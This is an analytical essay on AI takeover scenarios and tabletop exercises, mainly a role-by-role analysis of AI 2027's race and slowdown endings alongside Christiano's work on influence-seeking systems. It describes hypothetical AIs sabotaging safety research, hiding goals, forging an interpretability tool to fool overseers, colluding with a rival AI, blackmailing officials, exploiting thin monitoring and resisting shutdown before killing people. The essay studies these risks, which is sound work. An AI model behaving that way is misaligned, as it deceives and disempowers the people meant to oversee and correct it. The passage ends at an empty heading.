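# AI takeover through institutions in scenarios and wargames, 2024–2026: which assumptions decide the outcome

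## How AI might gain power, and how to examine a scenario about it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical course of events in which artificial intelligence systems replace people in deciding what happens to a society. Forecasters and research institutes have explored the idea in detail through month-by month stories and through games in which officials and specialists act out a crisis. In many of them, the AI starts with work that people give it, not with an attack. A company uses it for research, a government asks it for advice, an army lets it plan operations, and by the time people object, if they ever do, it is hard to remove. The endings range from human extinction to prosperity under a small committee. Much of this variation comes from what the writers or designers assumed about the AI's abilities, its goals and the people who could overrule it.

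### Agentic takeover and institutional embedding

In an agentic takeover, an AI system with its own goals acts to gain power that people did not intend to give it. In institutional embedding, companies, governments or armed forces give AI systems working roles and come to depend on them. Embedding can happen whether or not the AI has goals of its own.

An invented case shows how hard it can be to tell which of these is happening. A finance ministry buys an AI system to draft its revenue forecasts. Six economists check every draft for a year and find the system more accurate than they are, so the ministry moves four of them to other work. The system then recommends that it handle procurement as well, because late purchasing data make its forecasts less accurate. The minister agrees, and the ministry saves money. Three years later, the minister signs what the system drafts, and nobody still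 at the ministry could produce a budget without it. A proposal to switch it off for a month-long audit fails because the ministry would miss its deadlines.

The memos, signatures and savings would look the same whether or not the system was seeking authority. If its only aim is to make forecasts that score well, this is embedding, and the dependence grew out of staff cuts, deadlines and a sensible remark about late data. The system might instead be misaligned, meaning that its training left it with goals other than those its developers intended. If more authority would serve those goals, it forecast accurately to gain access and asked for procurement because procurement moves money.

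The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay whose concerns he said were not new. It tells a story in two parts, neither of which involves a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. In Part I, organisations use machine learning to pursue what they can measure, such as profit or reported crime. These measures drift away from what people care about, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over events. In Part II, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and early on they gain it mostly by being useful and looking harmless. Christiano used neither of the modern terms, and he saw no clear line between a system whose measure has broken down and one that was never pursuing the measure.

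Christiano also explained why good behaviour is weak evidence that a system isn't seeking influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an influence-seeking system will score well because a high score helps it gain influence. If developers then give more authority to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for such a system. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he was worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking and few match the intended one. He took only limited comfort from the possibility that training, which changes a system in small steps, might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If a system reached that point with an imperfect grasp of its goal, a little more influence-seeking would raise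 its score just as a little more understanding would.

The ministry could still check whether the system's errors tend to expand its own role, or set up a test in which giving honest advice would reduce its access, though a capable system might recognise the test. If the ministry is merely dependent on the system, it can rehire economists and practise working without it for a month, but a misaligned system would have a reason to talk the minister out of both. Using a second AI as an auditor would not be a safe answer either, because, as Christiano pointed out, automated safeguards come under the same pressure towards influence-seeking as the systems they watch.

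On a combined path, an AI with its own goals gains power mainly through roles that institutions gave it. The ministry's system is on such a path if it is misaligned. An agentic takeover can also bypass institutions, for instance when an AI copies itself out of its developer's data centre and builds up strength in hiding. The combined path requires both that the AI is misaligned and that people keep giving it authority. An author who drops either assumption needs another route to the same ending.

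### Influence, resources and force

Stories about AI often move between three kinds of power without distinguishing them. An AI influences decisions when people still make them but follow its advice. It controls resources when it can itself direct money, factories or compute (the hardware and processing time that AI runs on). It uses open force when it kills people, destroys things or physically stops anyone who interferes.

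The ministry's system has influence once the minister trusts its forecasts, and it controls resources once it can place an order without a signature. It has no force, so if the prime minister sent two technicians to unplug it, they would succeed, though that year's budget would suffer badly. A scenario in which the system ends up ruling the country has to explain how that changes. AI 2027, by the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains it in its race ending, where the AI first advises policymakers and the military, then gets robots built, and only then releases a bioweapon.

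Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, offer useful terms for describing how an AI could turn influence into resources. They separate an AI's deployment context (what it is for and where it works), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with those means). In the ministry, the link to the purchasing system is an affordance, and the right to order without a signature is a permission. They recommend that organisations grant only the permissions a task needs, and they warn that highly advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. An adviser with no budget could acquire one this way.

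The comments on Christiano's essay include a dispute over whether a takeover needs force. He had described "bloodless revolutions", in which influence-seeking systems operate legally or by deception and leaders find that they hold office without control. Military commanders might find an order ignored, and their emergency response might then fail for the same reason. Carl Shulman objected that this description misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control. He argued that every army worth anything would be robotic by that stage, so the AIs would command military force that humanity could not overcome even if it united. His correction seems right, because a scenario that ends without a battle still depends on an assumption about who would win one.

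### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment when people in the scenario could still take power back from the AI. It may come long before any violence. If only one ministry runs on the AI, the scenario may never reach that point, because the rest of the state can step in, but nobody may be left to do so once the courts, the police and the army all run on the same system.

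Christiano described the mechanism in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. He imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people could not undo this because they would have no other way to get the work done and the system could stop them. By then, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI, and these AIs would not want the change reversed.

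The two parts of Christiano's 2019 essay differ on whether there is a clear turning point. In the story of drifting measures, there may be no single point when people agree that things have gone wrong, since many of them really are getting richer. In the story of influence-seekers, the turning point comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems gain more by controlling what comes after a catastrophe than by cooperating with existing institutions. Christiano expected the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would first become impossible.

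Many exercises refer to loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on whether people could recover control. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear path back. Stix and colleagues' own scale runs from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction. They left out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so the scale has no obvious place for a society that survives but can never again overrule its AI, which is how several of the scenarios about institutions end.

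### Scenarios and tabletop exercises

A scenario is a written story, with dates, of how events could unfold, and the writer chooses the outcome. A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play officials, companies or AIs and talk through their moves in an imagined crisis. The format comes from emergency planning. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Tabletop exercises* describes members of an emergency team meeting informally to discuss their roles. A facilitator runs the exercise and tells the players how the world changes.

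A scenario's writers choose how it ends, even when they offer more than one ending. AI 2027 has two, which split at the point where the leading AI company either races on or slows down. In a tabletop exercise, the ending depends on the players' moves and on adjudication, in which a facilitator, rules or dice determine whether a move succeeds. Adjudication can shape much of the plot. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris of Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race between states and companies. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That link came from the moderator's view of Chinese policy, and a moderator with a different view could have let the ban pass with little consequence.

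Games can surprise their designers, which finished stories cannot, but some games leave more open than others. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page reports more than 30 runs of its exercise. In some the AI follows human intentions, in others it turns out misaligned, and a few escalate to a world war. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, reports on four runs of a game that leaves less open. In Robot Insurgency, players advise the US president after a huge cyberattack. Whatever a group recommends in the first turn, it learns in the second that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The players could still surprise the designers on the matters the game was meant to explore, which were how officials would reason, what information they would ask for and which capabilities they would find lacking.

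The two formats also leave different records. Anyone can go through a scenario line by line and dispute a step, but the public sees a game only through someone's summary. At RAND, notetakers follow the discussion and analysts combine the notes from several runs into one report. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games of Intelligence Rising in four years. Players have written their own accounts of the AI Futures exercise. One is *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* by Adler, who played the AI after a dice roll determined that it would put its survival above doing right by humanity.

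The table lists the main exercises. Besides AI 2027 and its variants, the written works are Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the story of Sable, an AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people could lose influence without any AI plotting against them.

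| Exercise | Date | Author | Format | Who decides what the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Dean | Scenario with two endings | The authors |
| Other versions of AI 2027 | From 2025 | Various | Scenarios | The author of each version |
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | 2025 | Clymer | Scenario | The author |
| Story of Sable | 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Scenario within a book | The authors |
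| *Gradual Disempowerment* | 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Analytical paper | Nobody; the argument needs no AI with a plan |
| AI Futures exercise | Before April 2025 and since | AI Futures Project | Tabletop exercise, 4 hours, 8–14 players | A player, within values that chance assigns |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 games over four years; study in 2025 | Study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Tabletop exercise | Rules and facilitator; players act for states and companies |
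| Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | Smith and colleagues | Tabletop exercise, 2 hours, 10–16 players | The script |

### What to ask of an exercise

A reader can begin by identifying which roles companies, governments and armed forces give the AI, and who could take each role away. If an AI commands an army in a scenario, an earlier sentence, often a short one, usually describes a person putting it in command.

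Changing one assumption then helps show whether the ending depends on it. For example, could the system still have become indispensable if the ministry had kept its six economists? An author who has written several versions of a story has already done much of this work, and the point where the versions diverge shows which assumption the author thought decisive.

Readers can look for the point in a scenario when the AI no longer needs people's consent. While it still depends on people to approve budgets, run power stations and build machines, the outcome depends on persuasion and politics. Afterwards the outcome depends on hardware, and a reader who found the politics convincing may still doubt that anyone could build so many robots in a year. It also matters whether the AI needs a plan of its own. If software without a plan would have led to the same result, catching a scheming AI would not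 have prevented it.

In a game, it matters who plays the AI and who judges its moves. Adler remarked that he was not a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A facilitator who believes that persuasion is easy can make up for that, or overcorrect. The rules and the script matter just as much, because they fix some results before play begins. If the rules treat AI purely as a tool that states build, the absence of an AI with goals is not a finding, and neither is the presence of rogue agents that the script puts in every run.

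Some assumptions are about things researchers can already measure, such as how fast AI systems improve, whether they deceive their testers and how much authority organisations have actually given them. A scenario that gives dates is easier to check on these points than a vague one, and that has some merit even where the scenario turns out wrong.

It is unclear how much any single exercise can show. Christiano himself wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, worried that readers would remember a vivid story of one danger and come to think of it as the main danger, or the only one.

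## List each role the AI is given: the race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good first test because it dates nearly every step, so a reader can list the AI's roles in order and see who granted each one. Its race ending follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until 2030, when an AI descended from OpenBrain's products kills almost everyone on Earth. People keep control in the scenario's other ending, the slowdown ending.

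Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. They published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in a podcast interview that at each point they wrote whatever seemed the most plausible continuation, and that the first draft finished with the race ending. They did not pick extinction first and work backwards, but they did choose every step, and they trusted the later ones less. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. They thought progress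 in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they describe. From October 2027 they were guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. All the roles that matter for the ending date from June 2027 or later, where they had the least evidence.

### Roles inside the company

OpenBrain wants to use AI to speed up AI research. By June 2027 it runs 250,000 copies of its AI system Agent-3, which write and test code on their own, and OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every month. Most of its human researchers can no longer contribute much. Over the next few months, its managers also start asking Agent-3 about strategy, such as how to divide resources and how to deal with the government. They are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice keeps proving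 good.

AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as misaligned but not adversarial, because it tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain's staff, which is sometimes different from what is good. It flatters people, and its advice is least useful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge. So far, Agent-3 is embedded in the institution but has not attempted a takeover. This matters later because the managers are used to following an AI's advice by the time a hostile one arrives.

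The hostile AI is Agent-4, which appears in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. In training, OpenBrain rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it cares almost nothing about people. OpenBrain puts it in charge of cybersecurity. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic while others attack it to find weaknesses, which further copies repair.

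This appointment is plausible because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February and Agent-4 is the company's best hacker. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics, partly because AI was improving so quickly at coding. But Agent-4 now guards the network it runs on, so if one copy hides something there, other copies are responsible for finding it.

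OpenBrain also relies on Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5, which is the most valuable role Agent-4 has. Agent-4 intends to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written rules. Agent-4 therefore has little reason to break out of the data centre, because OpenBrain will give it what it wants as long as it appears obedient. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an AI in this position would probably find escape too risky, since someone would eventually notice. They also listed reasons it might try anyway, including that a loyal successor might be hard to make.

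### The 6–4 vote

OpenBrain catches Agent-4, but the evidence convinces only some people. In tests, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that they had been putting effort into sabotaging it. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while it is doing unrelated work, though these probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable.

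In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The White House responds to the outcry with an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on Agent-4 and that there is a serious chance of a takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. They argue that a pause would give up America's lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, options that seem extreme to them. The chief executive, who pretends to be neutral, suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

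The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs go away without solving the problem.

This vote is the scenario's branch point, and two members could have reversed the result by changing their votes. AI 2027 does not describe Agent-4 lobbying any of them, so an ambiguous test result and fear of China decide the vote. The treaty they dismissed was also more likely than the majority supposed. By August, Chinese overtures about arms control had already reached American diplomats, though they led nowhere.

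### Roles in government, the military and industry

OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November, as 400,000 copies with a shared memory. Agent-5 is better at corporate politics than any group of people. It hides anything that would make the committee stop, and it supplies evidence that encourages trust. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, this evidence includes a fake tool for reading the AI's internal workings, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also shows the committee that with more autonomy it could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, develop profitable products, lobby the government, and help the military win the arms race. The committee is delighted and agrees to give it more autonomy.

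Meanwhile, China's leader is frightened by the case that the AI is misaligned, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The US president turns him down in November because America is winning, with DeepCent now three months behind, even though the reason to continue in October was that the lead was narrow. Leaders who reason like this would continue whatever the size of the lead, so the race depends partly on an assumption about how these particular people make decisions.

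In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders start talking to Agent-5 directly, most of them for hours every day. It gives them better advice than any employee could, but it slants that advice slightly and trades favours among them. Copies that handle secrets run on separate, secure machines, but Agent-5 has built in ways for them to pass on crucial information. Officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who do.

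By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's compute and is available to the public. It still needs permission for major decisions but nearly always gets it. It tells the US military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises to match them within a few months. The commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs have already agreed to support each other's interests against humans.

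Both governments then create special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Agent-5 directs the human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them how to build each part of a factory. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is meant to help both countries flourish, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. Life is very good for a while, as most diseases are cured and poverty ends. In early 2030 the robot economy runs out of room, and Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way, releases biological weapons in major cities and hunts down the survivors with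 drones.

AI 2027 does not rate how reversible each role is, so the table's last column is an inference from its passages on monitoring and on the last chance of human control.

| Role | Who granted it | Reason | Check lost | Could people still withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 advises on company strategy (June 2027) | OpenBrain's leaders | Good record on short-term decisions | The leaders' own scepticism | Yes, at little cost |
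| Agent-4 runs cybersecurity (September 2027) | OpenBrain | Best hacker available; fear of Chinese spies | Independent watch over the network it runs on | Yes, by going back to Agent-3 and losing speed |
| Agent-4 designs its successor (from September 2027; vote in October) | OpenBrain, then the Oversight Committee by 6–4 | DeepCent two months behind; no proof of misalignment | The safety team's chance of stopping the work | Yes, until Agent-5 is running |
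| Agent-5 gets autonomy in business, lobbying and defence work (November 2027) | Oversight Committee | Hope of a decisive win over China | Honest evidence about what the AI is doing | Yes, but the committee sees no reason to |
| Agent-5 advises senior officials (December 2027) | The administration and the officials themselves | Better advice than any employee gives | Advice from people who don't depend on it | Probably for the last time |
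| Agent-5 enters the military (2028) | US military leaders | Fear of new Chinese weapons | Human approval of military action | Very unlikely |
| Agent-5 directs the special economic zones (2028) | US government, with private investors | Faster arms production; profit | Regulation and human management | Very unlikely |
| Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AIs (2029) | US and Chinese governments | End of the arms race | A rival AI that could oppose it | No |

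People gave the AI every role in the table, each time for a reason that a board or ministry could have stated openly. The AI gets information and trust first. It gets weapons only in 2028, from commanders who already rely on its advice.

### Why Agent-5 waits

AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, about 30 months before the killing starts. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup that month, using the disruption as a pretext, but people could probably still switch it off if it tried. It therefore works within the existing political system and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

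Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 waits because it cares much more about reliability than speed. It wants to colonise space eventually, and would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could reach by starting a few years late. It could lose everything in a failed coup, since people still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. Consensus-1 later waits for a similar reason, and people trust it more with every week that passes without incident.

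AI 2027 puts the point of no return in a month when people could still shut Agent-5 down, but after which there is no real likelihood that they will decide to. The date therefore rests on a political judgement that officials who depend on Agent-5 will never learn enough, or worry enough, to act against it. Congress and the courts would not stop OpenBrain either, according to a note on early 2027, because they would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

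A reader may find this too bleak. Perhaps a few hostile senators would keep their own advisers, or a general would insist on a manual switch. That reader could accept the rest of the story but move the point of no return to late 2028, when robots and autonomous weapons let the AI use force itself. People would then have about another year to change their minds.

Waiting is also safe only if nobody overtakes Agent-5 in the meantime. AI 2027 has one dominant American company, whereas AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) begins by noting that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. An AI with strong competitors a month behind it might not be able to wait 30 months.

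### The assumptions at work

The race ending is a combined path because it assumes that Agent-4's goals are hostile. AI 2027 treats this assumption as uncertain and calls it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. Even a little concern might lead a very rich AI to leave people alive, so people could lose control without dying.

Agent-4 can hide its goals partly because, from March 2027, OpenBrain's systems reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be importantly different and more optimistic. A reader who doubts the ending could start with this forecast about how AIs will reason, because it concerns an engineering choice that companies can make and outsiders can ask about.

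Agent-4 must also build a successor that shares its aims, which OpenBrain failed to do. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, suggests that Agent-4 might be reluctant to create Agent-5 without strong guarantees and might even hold back work on its own replacement. The scenario's notes partly answer the objection by saying that Agent-4 is better at this research than any human and can test designs that contain copies of itself. Still, it has only about two months to solve a problem that its makers could not. If it needed two years, the committee would have many more chances to vote again.

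Two months sounds possible because of the number and speed of the copies. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to its secret work, while Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at up to 60 times human speed. Commentators disagree about this part of the scenario. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts the emphasis on AI that improves AI among the core things the scenario gets right. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes an assumption it finds implicit in the scenario, that the leading AI rapidly gains "godlike" economic and destructive powers. If progress were much slower, the staff would have time to check Agent-4's work and learn from its mistakes, and the later roles would come years apart.

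OpenBrain relies on weaker AIs to watch stronger ones, because people can't read so much output. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if a company spends 1% of its compute on monitoring, and the monitor costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it can check about a tenth of what Agent-4 computes. Monitoring gets worse with Agent-5, which is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4. OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable system, so it leaves most of the monitoring to the obsolete Agent-2. Agent-4, which is colluding with Agent-5, also does some of it. People can still read all of Agent-5's code, but they can't understand it.

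The warning signs have to be ambiguous for the vote to happen as it does. It is hard to imagine six members voting to continue if they had clear proof of sabotage, and there would have been no vote without any evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, so AI 2027 may give people a better chance of detecting it than they would really have. A reader who thinks detection is even harder than Kokotajlo and Lifland do should find the race ending more likely, because an undetected Agent-4 would carry on.

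DeepCent's two-month lag matters most in October, when it gives the majority a reason to continue. In 2028 it also gives the military a reason to hand over weapons. The factories depend less on DeepCent being close behind. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that ordinary economic competition would drive the robot build-up even without a threat from China, though he accepted that international regulation could slow it. Removing China from the story would therefore weaken the case for the military role but leave Agent-5 with a good way to get money and machines.

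The last assumption is that the American and Chinese AIs can make a deal. *AI 2027 Response* finds this implausible because one is much more powerful than the other and they would struggle to agree on terms. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs design a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals and gradually replaces both of them while each side watches for cheating. The scenario acknowledges that the replacement stage would be tricky. The deal is important to the plot because the Chinese AI is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is doing. Without a deal, it would have a motive to expose Agent-5 and could take its evidence to Beijing. People would then know about the conflict that followed, though they might not win it.

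### An ordinary lobbyist in Agent-5's place

The AI Futures Project argued that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. It expected readers to object that the ending depends on an AI that can talk anyone into anything, and said it was deliberately not claiming that Agent-5 could do this. One way to test the argument is to go back through the roles and assume that Agent-5 is still a brilliant engineer but a mediocre politician.

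The claim holds up well for most of 2027. Agent-3 becomes a strategy adviser because its advice works, and Agent-4 gets the cybersecurity role because it is good at hacking. Before the vote, people argue Agent-4's case on its behalf. In November, the committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and it wants to hear that it can beat China. An average lobbyist with working prototypes and a forged safety tool could convince it of that. But forging the tool takes exceptional engineering skill, so the ending now depends more on the monitors failing and on nobody outside the company being able to examine the tool.

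Agent-5 could also still act as an adviser in December if it were only as persuasive as an ordinary lobbyist. Officials would still use a system that explained complicated issues better and faster than their staff, though they might not think of it as their best friend. In AI 2027, even suspicious safety researchers often mellow after long conversations with Agent-5. A less persuasive system would be less likely to reassure them, and some of those who remained suspicious would have friends in Congress. The ending would then depend on those critics having no evidence that a senator could use.

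Secrecy also becomes harder, because the claim in AI 2027 covers strategy as well as charm. Agent-5 occasionally does something it must never be caught doing, such as blackmailing an official, and it relies on superb judgement about when that is safe. If an ordinary lobbyist's judgement left a 1% risk of exposure each time, the chance of at least one exposure after 100 such acts would be about 63%. Exposure might not stop the takeover, since the committee saw evidence against Agent-4 and voted to continue. But the race ending would then depend on people making the same choice again, perhaps several times and despite stronger evidence.

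The military role in 2028 is harder still. Lobbyists persuade governments to buy weapons by pointing to an enemy's build-up, and in this story the build-up soon becomes real because the Chinese AI is making the same case in Beijing. Asking commanders to take people out of the loop is a much bigger request. An ordinary lobbyist would face competing contractors, intelligence officers with their own sources, and generals who dislike giving up command. To get past them without exceptional persuasion, Agent-5 would need to control the intelligence they see, or have such a clear advantage in war games that keeping people in the loop looked like a way to lose. AI 2027 mentions both possibilities in its notes, which list military intelligence among the uses Agent-5 could offer and describe it as by far the best strategist in every simulation.

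The 2029 treaty is the hardest event to reconcile with the claim. Two hostile governments let their AIs propose a common successor, check its hardware and then replace the systems that their armies depend on. No ordinary lobbyist has won anything comparable. Without extraordinary persuasion, AI 2027 requires both governments to depend so heavily on their AIs that they cannot check the design independently, and it requires the two AIs to keep their agreement secret throughout.

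The rest of the takeover depends on factories. By late 2029 everyone in the story knows that the AIs would overpower them in a fight, so Consensus-1's charm hardly matters. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent managers could convert the economy about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. Kokotajlo argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that the best industrialists already build much faster than ordinary ones, which suggests that human ability is nowhere near the limit. He called the fivefold figure a guess. If permits, mines and machine tools held the conversion to wartime speed, Agent-5 would need people's cooperation for several more years and would have only an ordinary lobbyist's skill to keep it.

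## Change one assumption at a time: the other versions of AI 2027

A reader can test whether an ending depends on one assumption by changing that assumption and keeping the rest of the story fixed. For example, someone who doubts that the committee in AI 2027 would have voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 can reverse the vote, keep the companies, the dates and Agent-4's hidden goals the same, and continue the story from there.

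It is hard to tell how much one changed assumption matters in a written scenario. Unlike an experimenter, who changes one setting and observes the result, a scenario's author also chooses every later event, and can make the change look decisive by giving one side good luck afterwards. People who run games can at least play the same opening twice with one rule changed. Readers of a written scenario have to separate what the change would plausibly cause from what the author added.

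### The slowdown ending

The AI Futures Project's slowdown ending starts from the same evidence, committee and two-month lead over DeepCent. This time the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and members' fear of misalignment.

The committee keeps Agent-4 running at first. OpenBrain starts by locking the shared memory that half a million copies use to exchange thoughts, so they have to message each other in English. Weaker AIs can read all of these messages. The alignment team, which works to give AIs the goals OpenBrain intends, uses the messages to find lies and train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise.

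The team then exposes Agent-4 by isolating saved versions of it from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and asking each the same questions about its research into how to read an AI's internal workings. They all claim that the techniques are too complicated for humans, but they can't coordinate the details, and their answers to follow-up questions contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem and was hiding the solution so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to older models such as Agent-3.

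Safer-1, the first replacement for Agent-4, reasons in English, so people can follow its thoughts. It is still misaligned because its training is much like Agent-4's, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Researchers try different training methods on it and read its thoughts to see which methods produce the intended goals. By January 2028 this work has produced Safer-2, which is aligned and whose thoughts people can still read. Safer-3 is too advanced for people to understand, but Safer-2 can understand it. By April, Safer-3 has designed Safer-4, a superintelligence.

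The slowdown is short. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him power over private industry, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. OpenBrain has lost its lead by December but is ahead again by February. When some people beg for more time to check Safer-4, OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

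In the race ending, Agent-4's supporters gave the same reason for continuing. People also judge Safer-4 mostly by tests and safety arguments that AIs wrote, and Agent-5 forged this kind of evidence in the race ending. An official who read the file on Safer-4 in spring 2028 would have trouble telling which ending they were in. The vote gave researchers time to catch Agent-4, but the happier outcome also requires them to find, within about three months, a training method that works. AI 2027 says this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions".

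### A committee with a superintelligence

The Safer models fill most of the roles Agent-5 has in the race ending. Safer-3 advises OpenBrain's chief executive and the President from February 2028. AIs then design robots, direct factory workers in special economic zones and support a military build-up. Safer-4 advises American diplomats through earpieces at a summit with China, and its copies later manage the economic transition from inside the government. Institutions depend on AI about as heavily as in the race ending, but the beneficiary differs because Safer-4 obeys people.

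Those people are the Oversight Committee, which now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. Some insiders fantasise about making the AIs loyal only to themselves, but researchers who can read an AI's thoughts could find such a hidden loyalty. Making Safer-1 reason in English therefore helps to prevent a human coup as well as an AI takeover.

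In the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to its AI, partly out of idealism and partly because members fear a whistleblower. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and he wins easily. According to AI 2027, the committee must eventually either give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy, and both outcomes are plausible. If the committee chose to keep its power, it could probably do so indefinitely. Citizens would then be no more able to overrule the committee than to overrule Agent-5, though they would be alive and probably comfortable.

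China's leaders do worse because they trust a misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, as an adviser and have built it into their armed forces. In July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to betray them in return for a share of outer space. Safer-4 agrees and reports the full conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy peace treaty. The two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements, and around 2030 they help to bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup. An AI therefore does follow the combined path in this version, but it does so in China and the United States benefits.

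The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending by following the course it found most plausible. For the slowdown ending, it started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, and the result went through several iterations. It says this ending is not a recommendation. It thinks the committee should vote to slow down, but it doesn't endorse many of the later choices. Because the outcome was chosen first, the slowdown ending shows one way people might stay in control after a different vote, but it doesn't show that the vote alone would usually be enough.

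In July 2026 the group behind AI 2027 proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), whereas the slowdown ending concentrates both compute and authority in one project. Under the group's "Plan A", as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing. The group gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

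### Would Agent-4 let OpenBrain shut it down?

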